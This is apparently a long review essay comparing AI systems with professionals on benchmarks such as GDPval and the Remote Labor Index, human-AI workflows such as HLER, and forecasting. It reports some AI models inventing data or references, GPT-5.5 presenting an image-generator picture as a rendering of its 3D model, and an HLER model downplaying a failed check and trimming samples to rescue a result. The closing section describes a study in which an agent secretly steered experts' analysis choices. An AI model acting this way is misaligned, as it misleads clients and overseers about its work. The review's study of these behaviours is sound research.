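The best-known blind comparison is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task includes a request, the professional's finished work, and often some reference files. A task takes a professional seven hours on average.

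Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work on 220 of these tasks. They received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, which they ranked. Comparisons took more than an hour on average. Every model did each task three times, and three graders compared each attempt with the professional's version. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, so it was often debatable which version was better.

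The graders could sometimes guess who had written what. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in 2025, when graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as or better than the professional's. It stood out for its formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 stood out for following instructions and calculating correctly. The graders' favorite was therefore not the most accurate model. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

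Better presentation probably raised scores too. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs had stray black squares in them. Patwardhan and colleagues told it to look at its pages as images before submitting them and to check its work for mistakes. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. We can't tell how much of the gain came from appearance, because the instructions also asked for correct content.

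Scores have since risen quickly. Brand and Burnham (2026) reported in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported scores of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Graders therefore preferred the professional's version to GPT-5.5's only about 15% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI, which is grading its own models against competitors'.

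I found no GDPval comparison with professionals for the newest models. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on other tests of professional work but not on GDPval. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval, on which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored about the same in July. But in February, Brand and Burnham described that version as using a language model to compare AI systems with one another, with no human work included.

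### What an hour of grading can reveal

A grader with an hour can find a broken formula in a spreadsheet or notice that a memo ignored half the request. The grader is much less likely to discover a document that the author should have looked for, and more than half of the GDPval tasks involve research. A grader who ranks two memos may also prefer the better-written one without noticing that both rest on the same mistake.

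Brand and Burnham also point out a problem with about 5% of the research tasks, which ask for work from a past point of view, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model with web access can look up what happened.

The tasks also leave out much of what makes analysis hard. Each request contains all the necessary context, and Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or talking to other people. When they gave models less context, the models did worse.

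A GDPval version of the foundry task would provide the accounts, the loan agreement and the customers' complaints, and ask for a two-page memo. A model might well write a better memo than a credit analyst. But the checked report in the original example was better because its author had found the loan and phoned the customers, and in the GDPval version that work would already be done.

Results from another benchmark, APEX-Agents, suggest that models do worse when they have to pick out the relevant material themselves. Brand and Burnham describe it as a set of 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Each task comes with a folder that includes files about unrelated clients and projects. In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 30% of the tasks.

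That score isn't directly comparable with GDPval's. A language model graded the answers against a list of facts, without comparing them with a professional's work, and the designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI. But the irrelevant files make the tasks more like ordinary office work.

### Would a client accept the finished project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a different test, built from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed as paid work. The projects include animated advertisements, 3D product models, architectural plans, music and some data analysis. The freelancers who supplied the work had an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork. A typical project took them 11.5 hours, but some took more than 100, which raised the average to 29.

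The evaluators know which version a human made. They look at the client's brief and the freelancer's work, then decide whether the AI version is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. In the first round, they had up to 20 minutes for each judgement and took an average of 11.4 minutes.

The best system in October 2025, an agent called Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1% that month, but the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also says 15.8%.)

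GPT-5.5 has a published score on both benchmarks, so a difference between models can't explain the gap.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly visual and audio projects |
| Human comparator | Professionals with 14 years' experience on average | Experienced freelancers |
| Average time the human work took | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Do graders know which work is human? | Not officially | Yes |
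| Average time per judgement in the first study | Over an hour | 11 minutes |
| Standard | At least as good as the human version | At least as good, and acceptable to a reasonable client |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% (April 2026) | 6.3% (July 2026) |

### Why the two scores are so far apart

The type of work probably explains most of the gap. Language models are much better with text than with video or 3D models. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, the faults included corrupted files, childlike drawings, and a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Report writing was among the few things the systems did well, along with some audio editing, logos and interactive charts.

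The Center for AI Safety found in July that AI success rates didn't fall as the human working time rose, although Brand and Burnham had also reasonably guessed in February that the length of the projects made them harder. Some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, were still too hard for the models, but they finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes.

Evaluators who know which work is human may judge the AI work more strictly, so a blind version of the index might give AI somewhat higher scores. Blinding would probably not close the gap, since a corrupted file is unacceptable whoever produced it.

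The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects better working conditions as well as better models. According to Brand and Burnham, the systems had a one-hour limit and little of the relevant software in the first runs. In July, each system had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

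Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when nearly every project fails, even if evaluators disagree about the few good ones. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time (0.975² + 0.025²).

Some of GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval could come from graders missing faults in written work, which are harder to see. A grader can tell within eleven minutes that an animation is clumsy, but may spend an hour on a credit report without noticing that a loan is missing. So the lower scores on the Remote Labor Index don't mean that its graders check more thoroughly.

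An attractive appearance can also hide faults in visual work. In one architecture project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture, but it had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the model to discover this.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge meant to open the files and inspect them as a client would. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. On earlier models, which the Center had used to adjust the judge, its average acceptance rate was about the same as the human evaluators'. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as they did, so it may be useful for tracking progress, but anyone who used it to decide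 whether projects were ready for a client would let through a lot of bad work.

### Depth in financial reports

Graders can pick the better of two reports without saying whether either contains an insight. Financial analysis is a good place to look for insight, because clients already have the company's figures and pay analysts to interpret them.

An early comparison favoured AI. CFA Institute's *Outperformed by AI* (2025), a blog post for investment professionals, described a test in which six models wrote SWOT analyses (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) of three companies. With detailed instructions, some models produced more specific and deeper analyses than the consensus of equity analysts. Google's research agent, running on Gemini 2.5, performed best.

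The post doesn't say who graded the analyses or whether they knew which were human. The three companies were also the most highly rated stocks in their regions, so the analysts' consensus was an easy standard to beat on weaknesses and threats. A model that lists more risks than enthusiastic analysts may have found real ones or padded the list, and the post doesn't report checking which were real.

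Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ANALYSISBANK*, measured depth claim by claim, although they compared AI systems with one another rather than with people. They sorted the claims in financial reports into four types. The examples here apply them to the foundry:

- A factual claim repeats the source: "Cash fell by 30% last year."
- A generic claim would fit almost any company: "Management should monitor liquidity closely."
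- A standard claim is one that any competent analyst would make from the data: "At this rate, the foundry will run out of cash before the loan is due."
- A novel claim combines facts to reach something that the source doesn't state: "Sales fell by half as much as at rival foundries, so the firm may be gaining customers while it runs out of cash."

Two people labelled 277 claims from two systems without knowing which system had written them. They marked 25.4% of the claims from the best conventional system as analytical (either standard or novel), including only 1.7% as novel. The other three-quarters repeated facts or were generic.

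The second system, AnalysisBank, did better: 15.3% of its claims were novel and 51.0% were analytical. It uses a library of reasoning patterns that a language model extracted from expert reports, including 3,889 patterns from 550 reports on individual companies. Each entry pairs a situation in the data with an analyst's response to it. In one entry, a line of revenue has fallen sharply, but by less than investors expected and less than at a competitor, so the analyst asks whether the company is gaining market share.

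To write a report, the system picks out notable facts from the company's results, finds patterns in its library that match them, applies each pattern separately and combines the findings. Most of the benefit depends on applying the patterns. When the researchers gave the final writing step only the extracted facts, the share of claims that a language model judged novel fell from 23.8% to 11.1%.

These results suggest that language models often write generic reports because they don't choose the right analysis, even when they have the necessary data. In a sample of cases where the library helped most, the researchers examined the novel claims they could trace to the library. For 42% of those claims, the conventional system had cited the same data without drawing the conclusion.

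The 1.7% figure shouldn't be generalized to current models. The labelled reports probably came from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, because the number of claims matches another part of the study that used it. The library made less difference to reports on earnings calls by GPT-5.1, a larger model. A language model judged 15.7% of the claims to be novel when GPT-5.1 wrote from a simple request and 16.9% when it used the library. On raw market data, however, the library raised GPT-5.1's share from 9.8% to 22.3%.

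The labels are also subjective. The two people's agreement on whether a claim was novel had a kappa of only 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more on whether a claim was analytical (0.49). The large difference between the systems is probably real, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Novel claims were also more likely to be wrong. In a separate check of Qwen3-8B's reports with the library, the source contradicted 8 of 28 novel claims, compared with 3 of 32 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model. Most of the novel claims went beyond the source, so the checker couldn't confirm or refute them from it alone. A client who asks for more insight will therefore have more claims to check, including some that the citations can't confirm or refute.

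Yang and colleagues compared the AI reports with human ones only by having a language model, playing an analyst and then an investor, choose between each AI report and one by a human expert. On earnings calls, it rated even Qwen3-8B's plain reports as at least equal to the experts' 88.6% of the time, although it classed only 6.6% of the claims in those reports as novel. Another small model lost more than half of its novel claims when the writing step received only the facts, but its score against the experts fell only from 99.6% to 96.6%.

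Human graders might have valued the missing insights more. But the result shows a weakness in any test where graders only pick the better report, because a report can win with little new in it. The study doesn't report how many of the experts' claims were novel, so we don't know how much depth the AI reports lacked in comparison.

### Speed and depth in interview research

Qualitative researchers study what people say about their lives, usually in long interviews. They often start by coding, which means labelling passages by what they are about. They then group the codes into themes and interpret them. Nobody can score the interpretation against a correct answer, so these studies depend heavily on the analyst's judgement.

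*AI Speeds Qualitative Research But Misses Patient Depth* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a comparison of human and AI analysis from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Both analysed interviews with 17 Ugandan women who were recovering from surgery for genital fistula, an injury that often results from childbirth. Each interview lasted about an hour. Human analysts took about 15 hours to work through the transcripts, while Versa, a tool the University of California, San Francisco built on GPT-4o, took about 2.5 hours.

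When the codes had to come from the interviews rather than a prepared list, the people produced 54 and Versa 39. Versa found the general themes, but the human analysis had better excerpts and captured more of the context and range of experiences.

This is weaker evidence of a loss of depth than the headline suggests. The researchers compared Versa's analysis with their own, so they weren't blind and had a reason to notice what the tool had missed. A longer list of codes may reflect overlap between codes rather than a finer reading. The sixfold gain in speed is also uncertain, because people had to do a lot of work to prepare the transcripts and write the prompts. A newer model than GPT-4o might do better.

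Some qualitative researchers reject the use of AI for interpretation in principle, however good the model is. They argue that understanding an interview requires more than extracting meaning from the transcript, because researchers also draw on their own experience, their relationship with the participants and an awareness of how their own position affects what they notice, none of which a model has.

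If one of the women says she has gone back to the market, a model might code this as "return to work". A researcher who sat with her and knows that neighbours often shun women with this injury might take her to mean that she can be among people again.

A defender of AI could reply that a model trained on a great deal of writing about stigma might suggest the second reading too. Researchers can test this, but the result wouldn't fully answer the objection, which is partly about who should do the interpreting. Someone who thinks interpretation requires a person with a stake in the encounter won't change their mind because a model produced the same sentence. A test like this wouldn't fully answer Quattrociocchi and his colleagues' argument about simulated judgement either.

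Another reply is that much interview research is less interpretive than this. A hospital that wants to know how many patients mentioned the cost of transport needs the answers sorted consistently, and the researcher's personal experience adds little. I think the objection is strong when readers want one person's considered understanding of other people's lives, but weak when they want a summary of what participants said. Most analysis for decision-makers is closer to a summary, although a director judging whether the foundry's owner is hiding something would also want the impression of someone who had met the owner.

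### Where AI work is preferred and where it is generic

Professionals tend to prefer AI work, or see no difference, when the request is clear, the source material is provided and the result is a document. Consistency helps the model here, because it can write a complete, tidy memo every time and a busy professional may not. In visual and audio projects, AI work usually fails for more basic reasons than a lack of insight, although the failure rate is falling.

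People call AI work generic when a good answer depends on noticing which fact is unusual and deciding what to do with it. Most of the evidence comes from small or older models, and GPT-5.1's results on earnings calls suggest that better models need less help. The problem may also be smaller when the source already contains a lot of interpretation, as an earnings call does, than when it is a table of prices.

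A grader who has to choose may well prefer a clear but generic summary of the foundry's accounts to a muddled memo with one important observation. The purchasing director might still get more from the memo if the observation is that the loan falls due before the cash runs out, or that customers are already looking for other suppliers.

In a better test, professional graders would judge each report's insights and check its evidence separately before choosing an overall winner. In some tasks, the most important document would be missing from the folder.

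## Which division of labour between people and models improves analysis?

People working with models usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the better of the two working alone. A hybrid workflow, which splits the steps of an analysis between people and models, therefore needs a reason for each step it gives to a person.

The usual argument for dividing work between people and models is comparative advantage, an idea from economics. Two workers can both gain by specialising, even if one is better at everything, as long as each does the tasks for which it gives up the least other work. Models search widely and draft quickly, so on this argument they should do that work, while people choose the question, judge whether the evidence fits the case and take responsibility for the result. For example, a model could read every filing on a foundry and list ten reasons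 for its late payments. An analyst would then decide which were plausible and phone the foundry's customers.

The argument for specialising is weaker for models than for human workers. Specialising helps when the better worker's time is limited, but a company can run a second copy of a model for a few dollars. If the model judged evidence better than the analyst, giving that step to the analyst would make the report worse, no matter how slow the analyst was at searching. A person improves the report only by being better at some step or by knowing something the model doesn't. Who answers for the result is a separate question, which depends on whom the director can hold responsible.

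### Finding analogies and judging them

Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam looked for such a difference in skill in *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Strategy Science). They gave two stories to 199 business students and eight models, including GPT-4, o3-mini and Grok 3 mini. One story, about treating a tumour with several weak beams of radiation instead of one strong one, suggested the solution to a problem about supplying a factory. The other, about dolphins, illustrated survivorship bias (judging only from the cases that remain visible) and suggested the solution to a problem about staff training. Some participants got a hint that one of the stories could help.

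The researchers measured how often participants used a story when it fitted (recall) and how often a story fitted when they used it (precision). With the hint, nearly all the models had a recall of about 100%, compared with 20–40% for the students. The students' precision was 70–75%. Most of the simpler models had lower precision, but the models that reason before answering came close to the students. A typical mistake by a reasoning model was to conclude from the split beams that each department needed its own training programme, which was a coherent argument but missed the survivorship bias.

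Sen and colleagues suggest that models should propose analogies and managers should choose among them. They didn't test this, and their other results weaken the case for it. With the hint, reasoning models solved the problems at least 60% of the time, compared with 9% of students on the factory problem and 37% on the training problem. A student who filtered those models' answers might have thrown out good ones. The students' precision was also measured on few cases. Without the hint, only seven of 107 students said they had used the radiation story, and it was the right story for three of them. Experienced strategists might judge analogies better than students, but newer models might too.

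### A research workflow with fixed code and human gates

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested a complete division of labour. Their system, HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), turns a dataset into a draft economics paper. Work stops at three "human gates" until a person approves or rejects it.

1. Agents examine the dataset and propose research questions. At the first gate, a person chooses one.
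2. Fixed code, written in the statistical language R, builds the sample and the variables. The model doesn't write this code afresh for each run.
3. The model proposes and criticises an identification strategy, the argument for why a result would show cause and effect instead of mere correlation. At the second gate, a person approves or rejects the design before seeing the final estimates.
4. Fixed code calculates the estimates.
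5. The model drafts the paper and reviews it. At the third gate, a person decides whether it is fit to publish.

In the comparison version, the same model also wrote the code for the data and the estimates, and the work moved between stages without stopping. Both versions used identical prompts for the reasoning steps they shared. Each version ran 25 times on each of four datasets: three modern health surveys and one set of Chinese population registers from the Qing dynasty. Three experts judged each run by majority vote.

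| Result per 100 runs | HLER | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Critical failure, as the researchers counted it | 16 | 72 |
| Question not feasible with the data | 17 | 63 |
| Causal design not credible | 35 | 69 |
| Report inconsistent with its results or sources | 22 | 71 |

The kinds of failure changed too. Invented references or facts were the main fault in 21 of the comparison runs but three HLER runs. Mismatches between the results and the text fell from 18 to three.

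### What the 16 failures leave out

The first row of the table doesn't seem to fit the third. A design that isn't credible is a critical defect, so how could 35 runs have one when only 16 failed?

The counting rule is the likely explanation. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if defective work got through. If the person at the last gate spotted the defect and rejected the paper, the run counted as successful "containment". At least 19 HLER runs therefore didn't count as failures even though their designs weren't credible. HLER would have had a failure rate of zero if the gatekeeper had rejected every paper, while the comparison version had no way to withhold one.

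If we count defects the same way in both versions, at least 35 HLER runs had one, compared with 72 runs of the other version. So HLER cut the number of flawed runs by at most about half, rather than by more than three-quarters. That would still be a large improvement for a change that did not alter the model.

People can also help by refusing to approve a bad paper. One run compared rural people with city dwellers before and after a rural health-insurance scheme began in China, to test whether the scheme had reduced inflammation. This method works only if the two groups had been following parallel trends beforehand, and the fixed code showed that they hadn't. The model's early drafts played this down and used smaller samples in an attempt to save the result. Later reviews treated it as a serious defect, and the person responsible for final approval refused to approve the paper.

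A purchasing director would rather have no report than a misleading one, but would still need an answer by a deadline. Zhu and colleagues don't say how many papers the gates stopped, or whether any of those papers were sound. The experts who judged the runs weren't told which version had produced them, but only HLER could have produced a record that ended in a refusal.

### Was it the code or the people?

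Another 80 runs on two of the datasets separated the effects of the gates from those of the fixed code. The table shows the failures in each group of 20 runs.

| | With human gates | Without gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Code written by the model | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Removing the gates from the full system added three failures, and removing the fixed code added five. With so few runs, either difference could easily be chance (p = 0.48 and 0.18 on Fisher's exact test). When the groups are combined, 11 of the 40 runs with fixed code failed, compared with 23 of the 40 without it, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.01). The gates made a smaller difference, with 13 failures with them and 21 without (p ≈ 0.11), even though refusals at a gate didn't count as failures.

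This is better evidence for fixed code than for people, but it doesn't explain how the code helps. Mistakes in handling data, which one would expect the code to prevent, were the main fault in only one run of each version in the main experiment. Other faults may have hidden these mistakes, since the experts recorded only the most serious fault. For example, a badly built variable could lead to a report that contradicts its own results. HLER also had extra software agents at the gates that the comparison version lacked, so the gates' effect isn't due to people alone.

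All 280 runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes in both versions, which could shrink the benefit of the gates and the code. Each run cost about a dollar in model fees and took 20–25 minutes. Zhu and colleagues didn't record how long people spent at the gates, so a manager can't work out how much it cost to avoid each failure.

### A formula for spending attention

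Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for dividing a reviewer's effort between a gate at one stage and general oversight of the project. The best share to spend at the gate is

λ = (1/a) × ln(c × n × a / z).

Here n is the number of candidate outputs the model produces, and c measures how tightly their quality clusters. Effort has productivity a at the gate and z in general oversight. If c = 2, n = 5 and a = z = 4, then λ = ln(10)/4 ≈ 0.58, so the reviewer should spend 58% of the effort at the gate. With ten candidates, the share rises to 75%. With one candidate and a much less productive gate (a = 1), the formula gives a negative number, so there should be no gate.

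Some of these conclusions come straight from the assumptions. The model includes a burden of coordinating the outputs, c × n × e^(−aλ). This burden grows with the number of candidates and only effort at the gate can reduce it, so it follows almost immediately that more candidates call for more effort at the gate. The model also assumes that effort at a gate always improves the work, so reviewers never reject a good paper or persuade themselves that a bad one is good. The experiment measured none of the four quantities, and the numbers above are invented.

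The researchers also predict that HLER should help most with the data least familiar to the model. The Qing registers, which had only two search results in the medical database PubMed, did show the largest improvement, from 88% failures to 16%. But the other datasets don't follow this pattern. Failures fell less on a Chinese retirement survey with 5,175 PubMed results (from 64% to 20%) than on UK Biobank, which had 18,601 (from 64% to 12%). The evidence for the prediction therefore comes largely from one unusual dataset.

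### Do combinations beat the better partner?

An experiment can show whether combining people and models is worthwhile only if it compares the combination with each working alone. HLER compared its system with a version that had neither people nor fixed code, but no researcher did the work without AI.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working with AI against each working alone. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better alone.

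People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, people alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the two together with 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the confidence interval included zero (−0.42 to 0.87).

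Most of those AI systems were not language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, repeats the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers up to October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, combinations again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without outlying experiments.

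The new analysis gives some support to dividing tasks. Combinations of people and AI did better, relative to the better partner alone, when each handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031). But the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that divide the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

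"The better partner" is also a demanding standard, because a manager has to choose between the person and the model before seeing the results. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, and few of them probably used the latest models. If models have improved more than the people using them, more tasks will now be the kind on which adding a person lowered accuracy in these experiments.

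*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of a hybrid workflow, in which people set the rules and sampled the output instead of approving every step. People wrote the protocol, and agents running on GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6 Astra searched for papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. A separate agent, running on Claude Fable 5.1, agreed with 83% of the inclusion decisions made after full-text reading, and found no wrong figures in a sample of 30. The disagreements were over papers whose text it couldn't open. These checks are small for a project of this size.

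People may also do better when they can learn how reliable the AI is. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the papers behind the 2024 result. When participants found out whether their answers were right, AI explanations were associated with people and AI together doing better than the better of the two alone. When participants didn't find out, explanations were associated with the combination doing worse. The finding is tentative, but it matters for analysts because they may wait a year to learn whether the foundry failed.

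### More material for busy analysts

Financial analysts' use of AI provides a test of comparative advantage. In December 2023 FactSet, a company that sells financial data, added an AI platform called Mercury to its service at no extra cost. Analysts could ask it in ordinary language to find data and produce charts and draft slides, but they still made the forecasts themselves.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compared reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, before and after the launch. The sample had 46,853 pairs of a report and a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024. After the launch, the reports that cited FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics and used 21% more methods than otherwise expected. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's results.

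The analysts' earnings forecasts became 0.157 standard deviations less accurate relative to those of other analysts covering the same company. The decline was concentrated among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. For the others, the effect was mostly insignificant.

Xue and colleagues conclude that the new information was sound but the analysts had more of it than they could check and weigh. To test its quality, they trained a conventional statistical model to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company accounts and recent forecasts. The model's accuracy didn't fall after the launch, even for the busiest analysts' reports. The reports also contained more conflicting signals, and those with more conflict tended to be less accurate.

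A FactSet citation doesn't prove that an analyst used Mercury, and analysts chose whether to cite FactSet. Similar tests with other data providers found no such changes, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation. The statistical model may have had an unfair advantage because its training data included later years. Still, the study is the best evidence here about professionals doing real work, and it suggests a weakness in the usual split, where the model finds material and a person judges it. If the model finds twice as much material and the same person has to judge it in the same time, the judging may get worse.

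In the foundry example, the analyst might ask the model for the three findings most likely to change the forecast, and the evidence against each, instead of everything it can find. Xue and colleagues recommend tools that rank and reconcile evidence, but they didn't test one.

### Combining two forecasts

A weaker forecaster can improve a stronger one's forecasts if the two make different mistakes. Suppose an analyst gives two foundries a 60% and a 20% chance of failing, and a model gives them 90% and 50%. The first foundry then fails and the second survives. The analyst's Brier score is 0.10 and the model's is 0.13, where lower is better. Moving each of the analyst's forecasts a third of the way towards the model's gives 70% and 30%, which score 0.09, better than either forecaster alone.

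The best distance to move is

λ = −(average of d × e) / (average of d²),

where d is the model's forecast minus the analyst's, and e is the analyst's forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). In the example, d is 0.3 both times and e is −0.4 and 0.2, so λ = 0.03/0.09 = 1/3. If the model's disagreements had no relation to the analyst's errors, λ would be zero and the model would be no help. Nobody can calculate λ for a single new forecast, so it has to come from a record of earlier ones.

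*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) applied this approach to 4,974 questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. The best of four open-weight language models had a Brier score about 25% worse than those forecasts, but adding the models to the forecasts still reduced the error by 3.35%. The corrections were larger where few people had taken part in the market or crowd, which suggests that models may also help with a question that only one analyst has studied.

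Tiwari and colleagues found that combining forecasts helped about half as much when the language model saw the existing forecast before making its own. They tested only whether the model was influenced, but a person who reads a model's forecast first may lose independence in the same way. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) advises teams to decide when to collect independent judgements before people and AI communicate, rather than keep a person "ceremonially" in the loop. The models Tiwari and colleagues tested had no search tools and made their forecasts after the events, so the gain may be larger or smaller with current systems.

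Results from other fields are mixed. A study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, found that groups of doctors and models together were more accurate than either alone, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes. But Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found no benefit from combining human and AI predictions about new ventures. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions did not improve even when combined with those of the best human expert. Both studies combined answers given separately, so they don't show what happens when people and models discuss a question.

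In Ming's (2026) study, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, 77 adults in teams of three made individual forecasts on Polymarket questions. Just over half of them had a model to help, and Ming later sorted this group by how they had used it.

| Forecasters | Number | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
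| Used the model to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone | 4 | 0.055 |

Overall, the people with AI scored about 0.136, slightly better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. The meta-analyses show the same pattern. The nine people who used the model to check a guess scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

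The results of the nine people who did best are weak evidence that their way of working helped, because Ming didn't assign it to them and they also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. It is also odd that people who mostly adopted the model's answers scored so much worse than the models. Ming calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

### A proposed workflow for intelligence analysis

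Some practitioners want to redesign intelligence work around a division of labour between people and models. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* proposes replacing the finished report with a continuous, searchable record of analysts' judgements.

The analyst first sets the questions and decides how much weight to give different sources and events. The system collects material, links each item to a person, organisation or other lasting subject, and flags what looks relevant. The analyst accepts or challenges each flag and adds context the system lacks. The system stores that judgement with its provenance, including the source and the step that brought up the item. It then updates its forecasts, and clients can query the record through a chat tool instead of waiting for the next report.

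In the foundry example, the system might flag a news story about layoffs. The analyst would record that the story came from a union during pay talks and give it little weight. If the foundry later failed, a reviewer could find that decision and ask whether the analyst had discounted the story too heavily.

Nobody may revise a stored judgement after the event, so the service can calculate its Brier score and trace mistakes to particular weightings. The authors keep judgement with people because a model's explanation may not reflect why it reached a conclusion. That concern is fair, though people can also be wrong about their own reasons. A stored explanation is still a useful record of what the analyst wrote at the time, even if it doesn't fully explain the judgement.

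Researchers had already scored the Canadian intelligence unit's forecasts, so the proposal overstates its case when it claims that accuracy in intelligence would become measurable for the first time. Linking each forecast to the many small judgements behind it would be new. The team behind the proposal is building such a programme and acknowledges that it doesn't yet have a long track record. The programme could also run into the problem that Xue and colleagues found if the system flags more than analysts can assess.

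### Which features have evidence behind them?

Fixed code has the best direct support, although that support comes from one experiment with one model. It suits steps with a known correct procedure, such as calculating cash ratios from the foundry's accounts, but not deciding what counts as failure.

The evidence for splitting tasks between people and models is promising but mostly indirect. The 2026 meta-analysis found an association, and the analogy study found that people and models have different weaknesses but did not test the split it recommends. The financial analysts' results suggest that a good split also has to limit how much material the person judging receives.

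Human gates can stop bad work, as the health-insurance case shows, but their separate effect in the HLER experiment could have been due to chance. How much they help depends on whether the people staffing them actually make the decisions. A gate before the results are known also stops anyone from choosing the design that gives the most attractive answer, and people don't need special expertise to provide that safeguard.

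AI reports often cite pages that don't support their claims, so it makes sense to check each claim against its source. None of these workflow experiments tested that step separately. HLER had far fewer invented references, but it changed several things at once.

A person is unlikely to make a model's answers more accurate when the model is better at the task, both have the same information, and the person can't tell which answers are wrong. In that case, giving the person the final say tends to make the result worse. An independent forecast can still help if its errors differ from the model's, and so can a fact the model can't access. With an hour left before the deadline for the foundry report, an analyst would probably improve it more by phoning another customer than by rereading the model's summary of the accounts.

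## Do human reviewers supply the judgement asked of them?

Hybrid workflows rely on a person to make the judgement calls. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, when experts work with AI, the agent writes the code and offers advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In October 2026 the company published a randomised trial that tested this assumption. Most of the time, the experts chose whichever option the researchers had secretly told the agent to favour.

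### A trial with a hidden coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined its advice service. The board wanted to extend the service to all farms if it raised productivity by roughly 3–4%, and to stop it otherwise.

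The board hadn't defined productivity, so the analysts had to define it themselves. They also had to choose a comparison method, which farms to include and how to weight them. Any of these choices could change the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

The analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each decision, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that option as its own view, raise it at the right moment and make the best honest case for it. It was not to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its view if the data clearly went against it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views were assigned.

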